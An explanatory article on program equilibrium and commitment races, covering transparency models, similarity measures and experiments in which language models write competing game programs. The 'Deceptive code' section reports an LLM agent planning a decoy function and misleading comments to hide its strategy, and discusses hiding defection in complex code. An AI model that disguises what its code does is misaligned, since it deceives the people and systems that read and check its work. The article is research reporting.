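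The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in 1984, for people whose intentions are visible to everyone. In such a world, a person benefits from becoming someone who always carries out threats, and the defence is to become someone who always ignores them. In Parfit's example, a man with a bomb demands a coconut, forgetting that his victim now ignores threats. The victim refuses, and both die.

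In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, a commenter objected that a commitment is useless if the opponent doesn't see it. A driver who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment, because it means acting on prior beliefs whatever the opponent does. Two drivers who each expect the other to look may still crash. Players in program games can also choose not to look. Every player's code is visible, but a player can submit a program that doesn't read it, such as "return 9".

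### Yudkowsky's reply

The strongest reply is Yudkowsky's argument that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. He proposes accepting unfair demands only some of the time. For example, an agent that considers 5 fair would accept a demand for 9 with a probability just under 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the opponent, because the agent's response depends on the size of the demand, not its timing.

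As before, the policy helps only if opponents foresee it. Against an opponent already committed to "return 9", the agent expects about 0.56, less than the 1 it would get by giving in.

Another commenter argued that the opponent can use the same method one level up, by checking which outcome the agent considers fair and punishing it in proportion to the difference from the opponent's own view. The agent would then have an incentive to adopt the opponent's idea of fairness. Each side is trying to shape the other's incentives and assumes that the other will respond. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents won't compete to be one level above each other, and will refuse the demands of anyone who tries. The commenter answered that refusing leaves both sides worse off, and saw no reason to expect all such agents to share the same idea of fairness.

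Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build will. He also pointed out that an agent has little incentive to bully others, and so little reason to join the race, if it expects most of them to have defences against exploitation.

Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thought every agent might simply try to win the race as cleverly as it can. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't resolve a basic structural issue, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

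*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that agents could resist such pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The note claims only that the proposed method can keep a slight conflict between the two sides' commitments from becoming a disaster.

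## Partly readable code and experiments with submitted programs

Real players rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule, the *transparency map*, determines which belief each submitted program produces.

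If the rule always puts probability 1 on the true program, the game is the ordinary program game. If it returns the same belief whatever the opponent submits, a program receives no information about the opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

The adapted version of a program runs its usual test on every program in the belief and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose Ann's DUPOC has a caution of 0.6 and receives a belief that gives 70% to DUPOC and 30% to DefectBot. It cooperates, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. If Bob has submitted DefectBot, Ann gets 0. The adapted DUPOC can therefore be exploited, unlike the original, which reads its opponent's code.

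### Changes that the opponent cannot see

Cooperation breaks down if a player can change what their program does without changing the belief it produces. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that produces the same belief in the opponent's program and takes that action.

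If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the base game. The reasoning is short when applied to Ann and Bob:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. Bob can switch to a program that defects but produces the same belief about him.
3. Ann's program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates. Bob gets 5 instead of 2.
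4. Bob gains by switching, so the programs were not in equilibrium after all.

One player who can deviate undetectably is enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such a player must play a best reply to the other's action, which here means defecting. The other player then does better to defect too. So if Bob can deviate undetectably, Ann gains nothing by making her code fully readable.

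In black-box testing, Ann can't read Bob's code but can observe what it does on a set of test inputs. Bob can exploit this by submitting a program that cooperates on all of those inputs and defects on any other. Testing deters him only if his program can't distinguish the real match from a test. The programs that simulate each other rely on the same condition.

The theorem does not cover maps that produce a different belief for every program, because such maps reveal every change. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether a more informative map always preserves the outcomes that a less informative one can sustain. More information helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes the inputs they respond to.

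### Ann and Bob with unreliable reading

A simpler model shows how partial transparency affects unequal players. The model and its numbers are not from a published source. Each program receives the opponent's text with probability t and a blank page otherwise. Ann and Bob consider an arrangement in which Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability b. Both submit the same program, which follows the arrangement if it reads its own text or a blank page and defects if it reads any other text.

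Suppose Bob submits DefectBot instead. He gets 5 if Ann's program sees a blank page and 1 if it reads his code, or 5 − 4t on average. The arrangement gives him 5 − 3b, so he has no reason to deviate if b is at most 4t/3. Ann gets 4b from the arrangement and 1 + 4b(1 − t) from submitting DefectBot, so she has no reason to deviate if b is at least 1/(4t).

| Chance of reading the code | Stable values of b | Ann gets | Bob gets |
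|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 4.25 to 2 |
| 75% | 0.33 to 1 | 1.33 to 4 | 4 to 2 |
| 60% | 0.42 to 0.80 | 1.67 to 3.20 | 3.75 to 2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 to 0.67 | 2 to 2.67 | 3.50 to 3 |

For both players to cooperate, Ann's program must be able to read Bob's code at least 75% of the time, while his program needs to read hers only 25% of the time. Bob gains more from cheating, so his code has to be more visible.

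Lowering transparency from 100% to 75% removes only the stable arrangements that are best for Bob. Below 75%, the stable range shrinks at both ends, but faster at the end that is best for Ann. The Nash outcome is stable only if transparency is at least about 59%, and the equal-gains outcome only if it is at least about 54%. At 50%, none of the four bargaining rules picks a stable outcome, and every stable arrangement in the table gives Bob more than Ann. Below about 43%, no value of b gives a stable arrangement. Low transparency therefore narrows the choice of outcomes in favour of Bob, the player who is more tempted to cheat.

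### Eight programs in a population

Duclaux and colleagues also computed what happens when players must choose from a fixed list of programs. They used a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Some of the programs come from a 2013 LessWrong tournament, run by Alex Mennen, in which entries could read each other's source code.

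Four of the eight programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run the opponent against simple test programs:

- TitForTatBot does what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent.

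With fully readable code, the equilibria fall into three groups:

| Example of a mixture that both players use | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot only | 0 | 0 |

The first mixture can't contain more CooperateBot. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, so it averages exactly 2 against this mixture and would average more if CooperateBot's share were any larger. DUPOC is the only program that every fully cooperative equilibrium requires, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9.

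The limits on CooperateBot would differ for Ann and Bob, according to a calculation that is not from the paper. If both mix only CooperateBot and DUPOC, Ann can submit CooperateBot up to a quarter of the time before Bob prefers DefectBot, and Bob can submit it up to three quarters of the time before Ann prefers DefectBot.

To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues used *replicator dynamics*, in which a program's share grows when the program earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. They started 1,000 simulated populations with random shares of the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 populations, and only DUPOC survived in eight populations.

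The choice of programs matters somewhat. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program. The troll that targets DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Full cooperation then emerged in 97.5% of the populations, assuming that proving a search's failure takes more characters than the search allows. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption, it emerged in 95.9%.

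This result covers selection as well as stability, but only for the choice between cooperating and defecting. The programs have just one cooperative outcome to aim for, and every member of the population has the same payoffs. To model Ann and Bob, a simulation would need a separate population for each role and programs that aim for different divisions of the gains.

### Lowering the transparency

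In a second set of simulations, the eight programs received beliefs instead of code. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. It ranges from 0, when the signal reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the opponent.

They blurred the opponent's identity in two ways. In the behavioural version, the belief gives more weight to programs that act like the true one against the eight programs. In the syntactic version, it gives more weight to programs with similarly structured code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, in steps of 0.01:

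| Caution | Behavioural | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, because they cooperate only when they give enough weight to opponents they would cooperate with. Under selection, every simulated population at or above the same threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges in the behavioural version, where they cycled and mutual cooperation occurred about 20% of the time. With a caution of 0.8, for example, raising behavioural transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 moved every population from defection to cooperation.

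The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also exist in separate ranges of low transparency.

The thresholds also depend on how the programs are designed. At every transparency above 0, each of the eight programs still produces a distinct belief, so no player has undetectable deviations. A program that recognised the exact belief its own copy produces could in principle identify and cooperate with a copy, even at a transparency of 0.01. The simulated programs can't do this because they only add up probabilities. The thresholds therefore show how much information these particular programs need, and a program that made better use of the same signals might need less.

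### A single measure of similarity

Programs can cooperate even if each receives only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) that a mediator could supply this number, or that agents might notice that they come from the same code base.

The simplest example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

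If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. A player who lowers their threshold by a small amount d also creates a gap of d. That player's program then defects with probability 2d and the opponent's with probability d. The player gains about 2d from their own program's defections and loses about 3d from the opponent's.

The same thresholds don't work for Ann and Bob. If Bob lowers his threshold by d, he gains about 6d and loses only about 2d. Equal thresholds are stable only up to 1/3, where each program cooperates a third of the time. At 1/3, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets about 1.78, so both do worse than with mutual cooperation. These calculations for Ann and Bob are not from a published source.

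Changing how the programs measure the gap between the thresholds can restore mutual cooperation. Suppose Ann's program measures the gap as three times its true size, while Bob's measures it correctly. Thresholds of 1 are then an equilibrium, and in this model no other factor works. If the factor is below three, Bob gains by lowering his threshold. If it is above three, Ann gains by lowering hers, because her program then defects much more often while Bob's defects only slightly more often.

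Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games. Every individually rational outcome that the players can reach by randomising independently is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. Their construction resembles CliqueBot. The measure is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and each program punishes if the measure is 1. Defining the measure therefore requires choosing the outcome first.

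More natural measures of difference narrow the set of equilibria, but only in games that treat the players alike. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a symmetric game in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions. They also assume that the measure treats the players equally, is lowest for copies, and reveals little to a program about an opponent that is very different from it. Under these assumptions, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

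This argument fails for Ann and Bob. Bob can copy Ann's program, but he still has his own payoffs, which are not a sum of separate contributions. It is also unclear what similarity should mean when the players face different problems. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has many possible definitions, especially in asymmetric games.

They also trained agents to play with such a measure. Agents that started with random policies and took turns learning to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. Agents first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies found partly cooperative equilibria.

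### When the payoffs are private

Even fully readable code may not reveal what a player wants. FairBot's text, for example, contains no payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players with private information who can reveal it depending on the other player's commitments, and proves a folk theorem for this setting.

A variant of Ann and Bob's game, with numbers that are not from a published source, shows why the conditions matter. Suppose mutual cooperation gives Bob either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If the players want equal gains, they should both always cooperate when his payoff is 4, and Bob should defect with probability 2/7 when it is 2. If Ann believed whatever he told her, he would always claim 2. When the true payoff is 4, this lie would raise his expected payoff from 4 to about 4.29 and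 lower Ann's from 4 to about 2.86.

Suppose instead that Bob can prove the true number. Revealing it could still hurt him if Ann used it to demand more. Say she demands that he always cooperate while she defects some of the time, and that he accepts if he gets at least the 1 he would get from mutual defection:

- If Ann doesn't know his payoff, her best demand is to defect half the time, which he accepts in either case. If his payoff for mutual cooperation is 4, this gives him 2.
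- If Ann knows that it is 4, she can defect three quarters of the time. This gives him 1.

Bob can avoid this loss by revealing the number only to a program that won't use it to raise its demand. His program can check this by reading hers before revealing anything. Readable code helps the players share the information that a bargaining rule requires, but they still have to choose the rule.

### Programs written by language models

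Language models can now replace the human programmers in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and had models predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

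The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also replaced all the other names in the code with random strings. Some weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

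These scores come from models available in 2025 and don't show what newer ones can do. The task is also easier than the central problem in program games, because the opponent is a fixed and very simple program. In the matches that surprised experts, two programs each reason about the other.

In the main experiment, Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025, wrote programs for both sides of a symmetric repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each run went as follows:

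1. Each of two agents, both based on Kimi-K2, describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a Python program.
2. The two programs play ten rounds. While they play, each has access to the other's current source code.
3. Each agent sees the results and the program that the other agent has just used.
4. The agents write new programs, until they have played ten matches.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent. They told the first kind to maximise its own score, told the second to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and allowed the third to mislead its opponent where that helped. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

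Agents of every kind generally scored highest against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

In both games, the programs read each other's code most in the first match and far less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which responds to the opponent's moves and doesn't need to read the opponent's code. The agents still adapted to each other between matches. GPT-4o, which classified the strategies, judged only 9.9% of them to be independent of the opponent's previous program.

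This makes the experiment weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its set-up suggests. Ten rounds are enough for tit for tat to reward cooperation and retaliate against betrayal, so the programs could cooperate without reading each other's code. A one-shot game would test program equilibrium directly, because a program could respond only to its opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the average scores of the three kinds of agent. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their own score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. But this analysis compares only three sets of instructions for one model, so it doesn't show that nobody could gain by submitting some other program, as Tennenholtz's definition requires.

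In a separate test, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two agents wrote their programs without coordinating, and each pair played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected against each other, so this improves on exact comparison. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Either suggestion could produce much of this cooperation without any judgement of similarity.

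### Deceptive code

Players in a program game can't submit one program and show another, but they can write code that a reader is likely to misunderstand. Some of the deceptive agents planned to do this.

One deceptive agent was playing the Coin Game against an agent whose program followed a fixed rule of always heading for the most attractive coin. The deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next step for each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, describe the program in comments as a slightly improved version of such a rule, and never mention simulation or looking ahead in the code.

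The program that Kimi-K2 then wrote contains neither the decoy nor any comments, and it carries out the prediction openly, under uninformative names such as "score_after". The deception was therefore much weaker in the code than in the plan. GPT-4o identified attempts to mislead almost only among the deceptive agents, but its classifications drew on the written plans as well as the code. They may reflect what the agents intended more than what would have fooled an opponent.

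How well such tricks work depends on how the opponent reads the code. Misleading names don't affect a search for proofs or a simulation, because both depend only on what the code does. They might affect a language model that skims the code, although replacing all the names with random strings lowered o4-mini's accuracy by less than four points. Complicated logic hides a program's behaviour better than misleading names do. Bob could hide a defection in code too complicated for Ann's program to analyse, but he gains nothing if her program defects whenever it can't verify cooperation.

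### Writing a program in reply to another

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) has a language model, again o4-mini, read the opponent's program and write the best reply it can. The model then revises the reply using error messages and scores from test games. The two sides take turns doing this. The programs themselves don't read each other, so any response to the opponent's code has to come from the model between matches.

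The method's programs quickly found the best combination of actions in three small games where both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest of these games, the best combination gives each player 11, but both can lose 30 if one of them chooses a different action. In a grid game where two agents have to collect food together, the results were unstable and got worse in the later steps.

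Neither player in these games has a reason to exploit the other. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the best reply to any program that doesn't read its opponent is to defect, so if both sides kept switching to their best reply, they would both end up with DefectBot.

The method also returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff found at any step, rather than the last pair. If Ann's and Bob's programs happened to cooperate at some step, the method could return that pair, with payoffs of (4, 2), even though either player would gain by switching to DefectBot. Picking the highest total also applies the largest-sum bargaining rule, which makes no difference when both players always get the same payoff but would favour Ann here.

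### Unequal payoffs remain untested

Duclaux and colleagues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies* used symmetric games in their experiments. Stastny and colleagues trained agents that faced unequal payoffs in the repeated battle of the sexes, but those agents couldn't read each other's code. None of these experiments combines readable code with a Prisoner's Dilemma like Ann and Bob's.

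The experiments therefore can't show whether separately written programs would aim for the same division of the gains. A model writing for Bob might produce a program that accepts mutual cooperation because it is the familiar answer, or one that demands better terms because Ann gains three times as much. The experiments also don't test whether a model writing for Ann would recognize that Bob's code needs closer checking than hers.

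Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's design would need little change to test this. In a ten-round match with Ann's and Bob's payoffs, the players could come close to equal gains if Ann always cooperated and Bob defected in three agreed rounds. Ann would average 2.8 points per round and Bob 2.9. Tit for tat, which the models favoured in the symmetric game, would respond to each agreed defection by defecting in the next round. To keep to the arrangement, Ann's program would have to find the schedule in Bob's code and confirm that he defects in no other round.
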